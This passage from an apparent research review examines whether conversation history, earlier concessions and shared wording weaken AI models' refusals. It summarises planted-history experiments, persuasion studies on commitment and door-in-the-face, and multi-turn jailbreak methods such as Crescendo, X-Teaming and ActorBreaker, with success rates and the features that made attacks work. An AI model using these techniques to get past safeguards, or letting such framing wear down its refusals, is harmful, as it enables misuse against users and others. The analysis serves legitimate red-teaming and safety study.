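The result for GPT-5 has more serious limits. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, against 7 for people, and two descriptions that long will nearly always share some wording. Both figures were so close to 100% that a partner effect would have been hard to detect. A finer measure, the amount of shared wording in each round, did separate real from artificial GPT-5 pairs, but only slightly. The GPT-5 games also ended early whenever a player broke the rules by giving away a shape's label, so each shape came up fewer than two times on average, against about four for people.

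Another limitation is that GPT-5 played with a copy of itself. Two copies of a model are likely to choose the same words anyway, so they have little need to form a pact about wording. A pupil, by contrast, uses words that the tutor might not have chosen. The study included no games between a person and a model. Such games would help, but the most informative test would keep the words the same and change only which partner had used them.

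Present evidence suggests that models repeat a partner's language, which is one part of human entrainment. They readily reuse names and, to some extent, sentence structures. They can follow a partner's shorthand, but they don't develop one without special training or detailed instructions. They also distinguish their own side of a conversation from the other, though this depends on role rather than on who the partner is. None of these results shows a model using a word because a particular partner had used it before. The tutor would probably have picked up "sample" just as easily from a pasted page of a textbook.

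## Experiments with planted conversation histories

The tutor might have said "sample" anyway, so the more important question is whether saying it changed what the tutor did next. Researchers can test this by writing the earlier turns themselves, which lets them vary the wording, the concessions and the user's persistence separately. These experiments show fairly clearly that earlier turns affect how often a model refuses, but they provide much weaker evidence that shared wording is the reason.

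### Harmful and benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel gave models a mixture of benign demonstrations, in which an assistant granted a harmless request, and harmful ones, in which it granted a request it should have refused. A new harmful request followed. They tested 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, presenting each request twice with different demonstrations. They used a classifier to identify refusals, and the compliance rate is the share of replies not classified as refusals. The four open-weight models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B.

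Let $N_b$ be the number of benign demonstrations and $N_h$ the number of harmful ones. Under the total-count hypothesis, a model's probability of complying depends on $N_b + N_h$. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, it depends only on $N_h$, because the model already grants harmless requests and more examples of this add no new information. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers affect compliance, but not equally, and benign demonstrations could raise or lower it.

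Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis, that compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations. They kept the total fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in three models. It hardly changed in GPT-OSS-20B, although the differences were statistically significant in most of the longer histories.

They then fixed $N_h$ at 8, 16 or 32, added benign demonstrations, and fitted a logistic regression to the results:

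$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of complying with the harmful request. The coefficient $\beta_2$ distinguishes the two remaining hypotheses. It should be zero if benign demonstrations are irrelevant, positive if they weaken refusals and negative if they strengthen them. With natural logarithms, adding $N_b$ benign demonstrations multiplies the odds of complying by $(N_b+1)^{\beta_2}$. The last column of the table gives this factor for $N_b = 31$.

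| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds of complying after 31 benign demonstrations are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 times as high |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 times as high |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 times as high |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 times as high |

Benign demonstrations made Llama and Gemma refuse more, had no clear effect on OLMo, and made GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more compliant. The effect on Llama and Gemma is substantial. Halving the odds of compliance means that a model that would have complied half the time complies a third of the time.

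Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. Gemma's results are compatible with another explanation, that benign demonstrations merely dilute the harmful ones, but Llama's results are not. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. Dilution alone could at most have returned its compliance to the rate without demonstrations.

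The results also count against an explanation based on wording alone. Some of the benign demonstrations were harmful ones rewritten to make the request harmless while keeping the general sentence structure. These produced the same trends as ordinary harmless requests, so the models were responding more to what the assistant had agreed to do than to how the user had phrased the request.

Length is another possible explanation for the effects of long histories. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), attack success rates depended more on context length than on the number of demonstrations, and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. But length can't explain why Llama and Gemma refused more as benign demonstrations made their histories longer. Dai and Patel also cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so their histories were probably well short of 131,000 tokens.

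OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when it began to treat the two kinds of demonstration differently. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, which means that 31 benign demonstrations would raise the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies with one marked as better, $\beta_2$ was −0.011 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

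One plausible explanation is that imitation teaches a model to be cooperative in general, while preference optimisation, which compares better and worse replies, teaches it when to stop cooperating. But the evidence comes from a single model family and doesn't show which part of preference optimisation made the difference.

**Order.** With 32 demonstrations of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the new request. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order made little difference in GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful demonstrations in the middle had about as little effect as those at the start, so what comes immediately before the request seems to matter most.

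This makes the tutor's few concessions look more important, because they came just before the request for the rest of the essay. It doesn't show whether the concessions worked through their wording or their content, since the most recent words should also prime a model most strongly. It also doesn't show that an early refusal has less influence as a conversation goes on, because the assistant in these histories never refused anything.

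### Copying the form and still refusing

Dai and Patel also tested whether replies that copy an assistant's earlier wording also tend to copy its compliance. They gave every earlier reply the same opening, either a neutral label or a cheerful promise to help, then checked whether each new reply copied the opening and whether it refused. The main test used 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful.

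Llama copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals. In the condition with the promise to help, 51.5% of its refusals began with that promise. Gemma copied the promise in 52.1% of the replies in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between Llama and Gemma, and GPT-OSS-20B mostly gave a standard refusal with neither opening.

The difference between copying the demonstrations' form and complying with harmful requests was even clearer when the proportion of harmful demonstrations changed. Llama copied the neutral opening 86 to 92% of the time whether 16, 32 or 48 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Its compliance rate, measured in separate runs without the opening, was 10.5 points below its starting level with 16 harmful demonstrations, 7 points above it with 32 and 17 points above it with 48. If copying the form led to compliance, the two rates should have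 risen together.

Convergence in wording therefore doesn't necessarily lead to compliance. Llama could copy the opening of an earlier reply almost every time and still refuse. Anyone who measures only how similar a model's language has become to the rest of the conversation could easily mistake this copying for a weakening refusal.

Gemma's results show why a correlation between wording and compliance would also be hard to interpret. All four models copied the openings more often when they complied than when they refused. Dai and Patel think that when Gemma refuses, the refusal determines the whole reply and overrides any format it has picked up. From Gemma's transcripts alone, the same pattern could be read as evidence that copying the opening led it to comply. If the tutor works like Gemma, its use of "sample" could be a sign that it was already going to comply.

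But wording did make some difference, and the direction varied by model. Llama and OLMo complied 9 to 16 points more often when the earlier replies began with the promise to help than when the same replies appeared without it. Gemma complied 19 to 23 points less often, perhaps because the promise made it more cautious or disrupted the way it normally writes a helpful answer. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate did not change.

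A fixed opening is also a poor substitute for a framing that two speakers have settled on together. Unlike "the sample", a neutral label doesn't describe the request, so there is no reason to expect copying it to make the request seem more acceptable. The openings also came from the assistant's earlier replies, whereas "sample" came from the pupil. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model that accepts a user's description becomes less likely to refuse.

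### One favour leads to another

The tutor made only two concessions before writing the essay, far fewer than most of Dai and Patel's histories contain. Experiments on commitment are closer to the tutor's case because they test the effect of a single earlier favour, as foot-in-the-door studies do with people.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. In 28,000 conversations, the model complied 72.0% of the time when the user applied one of the principles and 33.3% of the time in matched control conversations.

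Commitment had the largest effect. After the model had given a milder insult or explained how to make a harmless compound, it granted the objectionable request in all 2,000 conversations. In the control conversations, it gave the harsher insult 18.8% of the time and the objectionable instructions 0.7% of the time.

It isn't clear that commitment was responsible, because the control conversations had no earlier exchange. The earlier favour also demonstrated the assistant granting a similar request, and the user worded both requests almost identically. Commitment, in-context learning and priming would all predict an increase in compliance. Separating them would require controls in which the assistant had granted an unrelated request, or a similar request in different words.

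Compliance in the control conversations also varied widely with small changes in wording. Each principle had its own control, and compliance across these controls ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% for the insult request and from 0.7% to 99.9% for the anaesthetic request. Running each prompt 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt but little information about how the model would respond to a slightly different one. Meincke and colleagues partly addressed this by adding three more insults and two more drugs. The average increase was smaller, at about 28 percentage points, but commitment was still the most reliable principle. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance only from 23% to 33%, even after the researchers excluded cases where the model always or never complied.

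In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger replication on three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, in 126,000 conversations. The persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, counting partial answers. Commitment raised it from 47% to 83%, which suggests that the earlier result was not peculiar to one small model. However, in the published example of the commitment condition, the control again has no earlier exchange.

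The newer models sometimes recognised a persuasion attempt and mentioned it in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make some of their prompts subtler. The results therefore don't show how well obvious versions of these tactics would work.

Appeals to the user's relationship with the model also raised compliance, from 19% to 26% for praise and from 23% to 45% for an appeal to a shared identity. A social explanation of weakened refusals therefore remains possible, but neither tactic depended on the model adopting a word from the user.

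**Ordinary help does not have the same effect.** Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether a harmless question works as well as a milder version of the objectionable request. The test used nine models, including the three in the replication, and 60 requests that each asked for a negative opinion singling out one real institution of a certain type. All nine models became less likely to give the opinion after first answering a neutral factual question about that type of institution, with an average drop of 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%.

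That makes it unlikely that having answered something earlier is enough to produce the commitment effect. The earlier favour probably has to resemble the later request. The comparison is imperfect because asking for an opinion about an institution is very different from asking how to make a drug.

**Gradual requests can make models more cautious.** *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 75 real cybersecurity questions. In the planted history, the assistant explained the task, discussed whether it was feasible and wrote a limited proof of concept. The user then asked for another one. The models fully complied 57.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% when they received the original question on its own.

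Compliance fell in six of the eight models. The largest fall was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 67 of the 75 questions to 20. The increases in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra may be mostly due to OpenAI's filters, which blocked 19 of Sol's direct requests and 10 of Terra's but none after the planted history. Among the requests that got a reply, Sol complied with about 79% in both conditions, and Terra with 60% and 61%.

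Some models seem to have refused because of the history. Of the replies that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that still complied. But compliance also fell for harmless questions, from 199 of 200 to 180, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had detected a harmful plan. Asking for another proof of concept also differs slightly from asking the original question.

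These experiments suggest that small concessions do not generally lead to larger ones. In the commitment experiments, granting a single similar favour made models much more likely to comply, but a longer series of related favours made most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested less likely to do so. Writing the outline and introduction could therefore have made the tutor either more or less likely to write the essay.

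### The effect of an earlier refusal

If the consistency explanation is right, models should also repeat their refusals. Yang and colleagues tested this with 50 requests whose purpose was ambiguous. They planted two exchanges in which the user made the same request and the assistant either granted it both times or refused it both times. The user then made the request again, word for word.

| Planted history | Full compliance, across eight models |
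|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Two refusals | 57.8% |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% |

The earlier refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while the earlier acceptances raised it by only 5.75. Most of the extra caution took the form of partial answers, which rose from 76 to 128 out of 400 replies, while outright refusals rose from 9 to 35. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, compliance again fell after refusals but did not rise after acceptances.

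Part of the asymmetry may arise because compliance had little room to rise: three of the models already complied with at least 47 of the 50 requests when asked directly. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 47 to 35 after two planted acceptances, below the 39 requests it complied with after two planted refusals, so it was not simply continuing a pattern of compliance.

Yang and colleagues also planted an acceptance of an unrelated request for help resetting a password. Compliance was 67.5% after this acceptance and 41.9% after refusals of the request itself. Much of the gap could come from the refusals lowering compliance, as they did in the main experiment, so it doesn't establish that any acceptance makes a model more willing. Compliance was 76.9% after an acceptance of the same request, so a related precedent seems to raise compliance more than an unrelated one. The related precedent also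 puts a relevant answer in the transcript for the model to copy.

These refusals were invented, whereas in Jordan's experiment the models wrote their own. Each model first received an extreme version of a request, which it usually refused, and then a milder version. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and salespeople and fundraisers use it on people. It worked on some models and backfired on others. Claude Opus 5 granted the milder request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the extreme one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

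Refusing an unrelated extreme request also had mixed effects, raising compliance in two models (both from Anthropic's Opus line) and significantly lowering it in five. But in all nine models, refusing the extreme version of the same request led to more compliance than refusing an unrelated extreme request. Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy expressed in its refusal, and that the effect depends on how much that policy covers. For example, a model that has refused to declare which institution is objectively the worst can still give a tentative opinion without contradicting itself.

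If that is right, the wording of a refusal could matter because it sets the refusal's scope. A tutor that says it can't write essays rules out "the sample" less clearly than one that says it can't write any text the pupil could hand in. However, Jordan inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not vary the wording of the refusals. The gains also disappeared on requests taken from standard benchmarks, where Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. An essay is also usable, so the benchmark results are probably the better guide to how the tutor would behave.

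### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have measured, in the same conversations, both how much a model adopts its user's wording and whether it refuses. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that models can be more likely to comply with a harmful request when its style is changed, for example to sound fearful or curious, but it deals with the user's style, not the model's adoption of it. Dai and Patel measured copying and refusal in the same replies, but the copied words came from the assistant's side of the transcript, not the user's.

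*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) may be the closest study of adaptation to another speaker. It had ChatGPT respond turn by turn to five real arguments over parking spaces. ChatGPT became ruder as the arguments continued, although it often hinted at insults that a person might have stated outright. Euronews (2026) reports that some replies contained profanity and threats.

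This is convergence in a broad sense, and it also weakened a safeguard, since developers train ChatGPT not to abuse people. But a model that answers an insult with an insult converges and breaks the rule at the same time, so the study can't show that convergence on one thing makes a model give way on another. Rudeness is also a matter of tone, which a model can match without adopting any particular word or description.

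Planted histories would make a direct test fairly simple. In every version of the tutoring conversation, the tutor would supply the same outline and introduction, and the pupil would then use the same words to ask for the remaining paragraphs. Before that request, the pupil would call the text either "the essay" or "the sample", and the tutor would either repeat the pupil's word or avoid naming the text. If "sample" raises compliance whether or not the tutor repeats it, the pupil's framing is enough to produce the effect. If it raises compliance only when the tutor repeats it, the tutor's adoption of the word matters. If compliance is the same in every version, the tutor's concessions or the pupil's persistence would be more plausible explanations.

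## What multi-turn jailbreak studies show about the role of history

Planted histories let researchers change one thing at a time, but most of the evidence on refusals over several messages comes from studies of multi-turn jailbreaks, which usually measure how often a model fails, not why. An attacker with ten messages has more history to build on than an attacker with one, but also gets more tries, can learn from each refusal, and can hide the purpose of the conversation until the end. Only a few studies measure the effects of these advantages separately.

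### From early attacks to current success rates

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, a jailbreak in which the user opens with a harmless question related to the real aim and asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. They compared this to the foot-in-the-door technique. In their main test, GPT-4 both wrote the messages and served as the target, with ten attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks. On average, 56% of attempts succeeded, and 98% of the tasks succeeded at least once.

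They also ran a small test of what the earlier turns contribute, using three requests that led Llama-2 70B, an early open-weight model, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the model's chance of complying from its first word, since "Sure" usually began a compliant reply and "I" usually began a refusal. The model had a 99.9% chance of complying with the third request after both earlier ones, but only a 17.3% chance after the second alone.

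The wording of the last message mattered at least as much. The third request referred to the swear word only as "it". When Russinovich and colleagues kept both earlier requests but replaced "it" with a common euphemism for the word, the chance of compliance fell below 1%. If the conversation had simply made the model less likely to refuse to swear, both versions should have worked. Apparently, the model still tended to refuse when the request named the thing instead of only pointing to it. "The rest of the sample" similarly points back to earlier text. The swear-word test was a single example on an old model, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

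Later in 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed how much automated tests had missed. Experienced red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, tested four defences built on a small Llama model. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. One defence had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but the red-teamers got past it on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests.

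About 92% of the successful conversations used more than one message. However, the testers weren't asked to try with a single message, so the figure doesn't show whether they needed more than one. Li, Han and colleagues point out that the comparison with automated attacks is also uneven, because the testers had several turns and a time limit, while the automated attacks had one turn and a limit on computation.

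The testers labelled each successful jailbreak with one main tactic. Two of the labels resemble a shared framing: getting the model to repeat or build on a harmful statement, and presenting the request as something like fiction or an emergency. But the tactics the study singles out as effective against all four defences were disguising the text, splitting the aim into harmless-looking steps, and asking directly. Since each conversation got only one label, framing may still have played a smaller part in many.

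Success rates now vary widely between models. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran two automated attacks on six models, using 159 harmful requests and up to five turns per request. GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Model attacked | Success with X-Teaming | Success with ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
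| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and revise the attack, did better on every model, but its success rate still ranged from about 14% to 80%. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and Yang, 2026), which used a different attack and set of requests, reports an average success rate of 80.1% at the first attempt across three models. A multi-turn success rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of attack and model, and is little evidence about conversations in general.

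### More tries and lenient judges

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns but only 35% with one, and suggests that longer exchanges erode a model's defences. Repeated tries could produce nearly the same result. If each of five independent tries has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$$

The true figure for independent tries would be lower, because some requests are much harder than others and a model that refuses one of those will probably refuse it again. Erosion may therefore have contributed, but a rise from 35% to 86% is not by itself evidence of it.

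Zhang and colleagues tested how much the search budget matters by running five published attacks under common limits. In the generous setting, each attack followed its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. In the limited setting, it had at most ten exchanges, could retry each message three times, and could not restart after failing. They also measured success when three different judges had to agree that an attack had worked. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

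| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The best attack appeared to be more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original conditions, but Crescendo did better when both were tested under the same conditions. Allowing fewer tries hardly affected Crescendo on any of the four models tested, but it lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 percentage points.

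Judges made an even bigger difference for some attacks. Most of Foot-In-The-Door's original 71% success rate disappeared when the other judges had to agree. The attack is designed to exploit small concessions, so the drop weakens the evidence that commitment works on models. Judges differ mainly over partial answers, such as a reply that refuses the final request but gives useful information along the way. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also reports that its automated scorers did not always follow the researchers' definition of success.

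However, Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation history in every attack. Their results show how much of a success rate can come from extra tries and lenient judging, but not how much of the rest comes from that history.

### The same request with and without its history

A more direct test sends the same final message twice, once after a conversation and once on its own. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this in *Automating Deception* with seven models and 1,500 scripted scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script had five user messages that began harmlessly and ended with the harmful request. An AI judge labeled whether the model had complied, and its labels matched those of human raters 98% of the time on a sample.

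| Model | Illegal activities, without history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, without history | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
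| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o mini's rise from 0.7% to 33.5% is probably the clearest evidence in this literature that history can weaken a refusal. Extra tries can't explain the difference, because the attacker had one try at the final request in both conditions. A hidden purpose or the framing in the last message alone can't explain it either, because the final message about an illegal activity stated the request openly and gave the same excuse each time.

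The four earlier exchanges must be the cause, but the comparison doesn't show which part of them mattered. The user had already mentioned the excuse, the model had already given answers on the subject, and the conversation was longer. Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test four exchanges on an unrelated subject, which would have shown whether any conversation of that length has the same effect. Jordan's neutral questions made models less compliant, so having answered something related is unlikely to be enough. The results may differ because Jordan's questions came without an excuse.

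Kumarappan and Mujoo also chose their scripts by trying many versions and keeping the ones that worked well. Since they were designing conversations, this probably favoured the condition with history. In those trials, more frequent mentions of the sensitive subject led to more refusals. They give no figures, but refusals would have fallen if repeating a word were enough to make a request more acceptable.

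History sometimes worked against the attacker, lowering GPT-5 Mini's compliance with requests for offensive content by about 11 points and GPT-4o's by about 8. The offensive-content results need some caution because the judge was instructed to count any reply containing quotation marks or double asterisks as compliant, even if the model had added a disclaimer. In a manual review, Kumarappan and Mujoo found no sign that this rule changed the overall trends.

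Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost all jailbreak attempts, with or without conversation history. Part of its resistance came from a filter that blocked some requests before the model wrote anything. Such a block protects users as well as a refusal by the model would, but it is little evidence of how the model itself responds to a conversation.

### Taking a conversation apart

Li and colleagues tested which parts of a multi-turn attack matter by removing them one at a time. Their method sets up an invented professional role with a legitimate-looking purpose, softens the wording of the harmful request, and then continues for up to seven turns. It also replaces refusals in the history with harmless stand-ins. The complete method succeeded on 94% of 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B.

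When each message was sent to the model separately, without the accumulated history, the attack's success rate fell by 25.5 points, from 94% to about 68%. Removing the opening role lowered it by 17.8 points, and no other removal had as large an effect as removing the history. Unlike a comparison between one turn and five, this test let the attacker make a series of requests both with and without the history. Still, most of the attack's success on this model did not require access to the earlier conversation.

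The 25.5-point figure also comes from a conversation history with refusals edited out. When Li and colleagues turned off the method's retries after setbacks, refusals stayed in the transcript and success fell by 19.7 points. Turning off retries also gave the method fewer chances to succeed, so the refusals may not account for the whole drop.

A separate experiment kept the final message the same and changed the history before it, a series of scenes. Shuffling the scenes substantially reduced compliance, and cutting each scene short also reduced it. Keeping only the last two scenes led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, so adding more of the original history did not always help the attacker.

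The shuffling result is hard to explain if only the amount of earlier text matters. It is consistent with Dai and Patel's finding that recent examples have a strong effect. However, a final request that followed naturally from the last scene may make little sense if shuffling puts the first scene just before it, and a model might refuse for that reason alone. A better test would swap scenes whose order doesn't matter to the story.

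Li and colleagues also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance fell in each case, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. A late refusal may have more influence because it is recent. Replacing the opening both adds a refusal and removes the scene that set up the conversation, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Together with Yang and colleagues' results from planted refusals, this is fairly good evidence that an earlier refusal helps a model keep refusing.

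Li and colleagues also looked for signs of gradual weakening inside Llama-3-8B by measuring its refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations whose strength correlates with refusing. Most of the drop came at the first turn of the attack. The final-layer reading fell from 2.35 for the original harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

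The reading fell at every step, which the paper describes as a steady decay. But about 94% of the total fall came at the first turn, so the figures suggest a sudden drop more than a gradual one. There was almost no history at that point to have caused it, but the request had changed and now had softer wording and a professional role attached. The low reading might even mean that the model no longer detected anything to refuse, since the paper notes that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce low readings.

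These results are more informative about how the user introduces a request than about what happens over many turns. They also come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B, the only one Li and colleagues used in the tests that removed parts of the method. The other models they attacked, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date mostly from 2024.

### How much of the conversation is needed

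If a conversation gradually wears down a model's refusals, cutting off its beginning should make the end less effective. Wei and colleagues tested this on attacks that had already succeeded. They took the last few user messages, sent them in a new conversation without changing a word, and let the model write new replies. They then looked for the smallest number of messages that still worked:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\}$$

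Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original conversation, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that still counts as the same result. Dividing $H_{\text{eff}}$ by the original number of user messages gives the share of the conversation that was needed. If the last two messages of a four-message attack are enough, the share is 0.5.

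They applied this to X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B and to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by a trained attacker called TROJail. For conversations of three or more messages, the average share was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger set of 111 successful five-message attacks, it was 0.51.

The two-message conversations are the easiest to interpret, because the share can only be 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, which means that the last message was enough by itself in about 54% and 64% of these conversations, respectively. In those cases, success did not require a shared framing or an earlier concession.

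In longer conversations, some of the earlier messages were usually still useful, but many were not. A share of 0.51 means that a five-message attack needed about two and a half messages on average, including the last.

Wei and colleagues also distinguish finding an attack from repeating it. The attacker chose the later messages after reading the model's earlier replies, so the first turns may have been essential for working out what to ask, even if the model didn't need to see them again. Early turns can therefore contribute to a jailbreak without changing the model's willingness to refuse.

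The measure may also underestimate how much history helps, because it records whether a shorter version worked, not how often it would work. Suppose a final message succeeds 30% of the time alone and 90% of the time after the full conversation. In three replays out of ten, the measure would count the final message as sufficient, even though the history had tripled its chance of success. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay many times, which would solve this problem.

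Another way to remove the back-and-forth is to combine all the user's messages into one. *M2S* (2025) did this with existing multi-turn jailbreaks and found that the combined versions often worked as well as the originals or better. A model that receives everything in one message has no earlier concessions to stay consistent with and has not adopted any of the user's terms. But the message still contains the framing and detail that the user built up over the conversation, so the result suggests that this material can be effective without the model's participation.

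The format can still affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a set of jailbreaks that can be delivered in either one message or several. The two versions had different success rates despite having equivalent content, and a defence against one did not necessarily work against the other. So a model may respond differently to the same words depending on whether they arrive together or over several turns, but the multi-turn version is not necessarily more successful.

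### Only the conversations that worked

A search for jailbreaks keeps the conversations that worked, which can make conversation history look more powerful than it is. Suppose 1,000 conversations each have a 10% chance of success, whatever the user said earlier. About 100 will succeed, and each will look as if a persistent user gradually persuaded the model. If someone reruns those 100, only about ten will succeed again. If that person also shuffles the turns before rerunning them, the shuffling will appear to have caused the drop.

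An experiment that alters successful conversations therefore also needs to rerun the originals. Removing randomness from the model's replies helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a history may work due to some accident of its exact wording. In that case, almost any change will make it less effective.

Some collections contain only successful jailbreaks, including the 537 conversations that Li, Han and colleagues published. For the *MultiBreak* benchmark of 10,389 attacks, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated candidates, tested them on several models, and kept those that worked reliably. They rewrote some of the inconsistent ones and discarded the rest. On one small model, the resulting attacks had a success rate 54 percentage points higher than the next-best collection. Selecting attacks this way makes the benchmark demanding, but its success rate doesn't show how a typical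 conversation affects a model.

Collections of successful jailbreaks also can't show whether entrainment weakens refusals, because a model that adopts the user's term in 80% of successful jailbreaks may do the same in 80% of failed ones. The public version of the human red-teaming collection leaves out the models' replies, so nobody can use it to check whether the models picked up the testers' language.

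Selection also happens within a conversation. When a model refuses, the automated version of Crescendo deletes the refused message from the model's history and tries a different one, up to ten times. Li and colleagues replaced refusals with stand-ins. In both cases, the history given to the model contains no refusals. Since earlier refusals tend to reduce later compliance, results from these attacks probably overstate how much an ordinary conversation would weaken a refusal. The tutor's first refusal stays in the pupil's transcript unless the interface lets the pupil edit earlier messages.

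Selection can also hide a weakening of refusals. Most automated attacks stop when they succeed, so the conversations that reach a fifth turn involve requests the model has already resisted several times. Success may be less common at the fifth turn than at the first because the remaining requests are harder, even if the model's refusals have weakened. The success rate at each turn therefore can't show how a model's refusals change unless every conversation continues to the same length.

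### How the explanations fare

Repeated tries explain a good part of the headline success rates, but they don't explain the effect of history on GPT-4o mini, because the attacker had a single try in both conditions. Concealed intent fits the swear-word example well, because the model refused once the request named what the user wanted. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini complied far more often after a conversation, since the final request hid nothing.

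In-context learning from earlier compliance fits the effects of recent turns and inserted refusals. The simplest version of this explanation, in which only the number of examples matters, doesn't fit the shuffling result. It also doesn't easily explain the GPT-4o mini result, since most of the earlier questions in those scripts were harmless. In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmless demonstrations made two models refuse more. For earlier compliance to explain the rise, a model would have to treat a harmless answer about a crime as a precedent for helping someone commit it. That is possible when the subject is the same, but many-shot experiments with unrelated examples don't show that it happens.

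The effect of inserted refusals also supports the idea that models tend to stay consistent with their own replies. But a jailbreak can succeed without this consistency, because combined messages work before the model has replied to anything. The evidence is mostly against word-level priming. Shuffling reduced compliance without changing the words in the scenes, although it did change which words were most recent. Repeating a sensitive subject also seems to have produced more refusals.

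These experiments leave persona drift largely untested, because none of them ended with a request on an unrelated subject. GPT-4o became more willing to help with crimes but less willing to write offensive content, which is slight evidence against a general loss of character. This doesn't rule out such a loss, because the two kinds of request followed different conversations.

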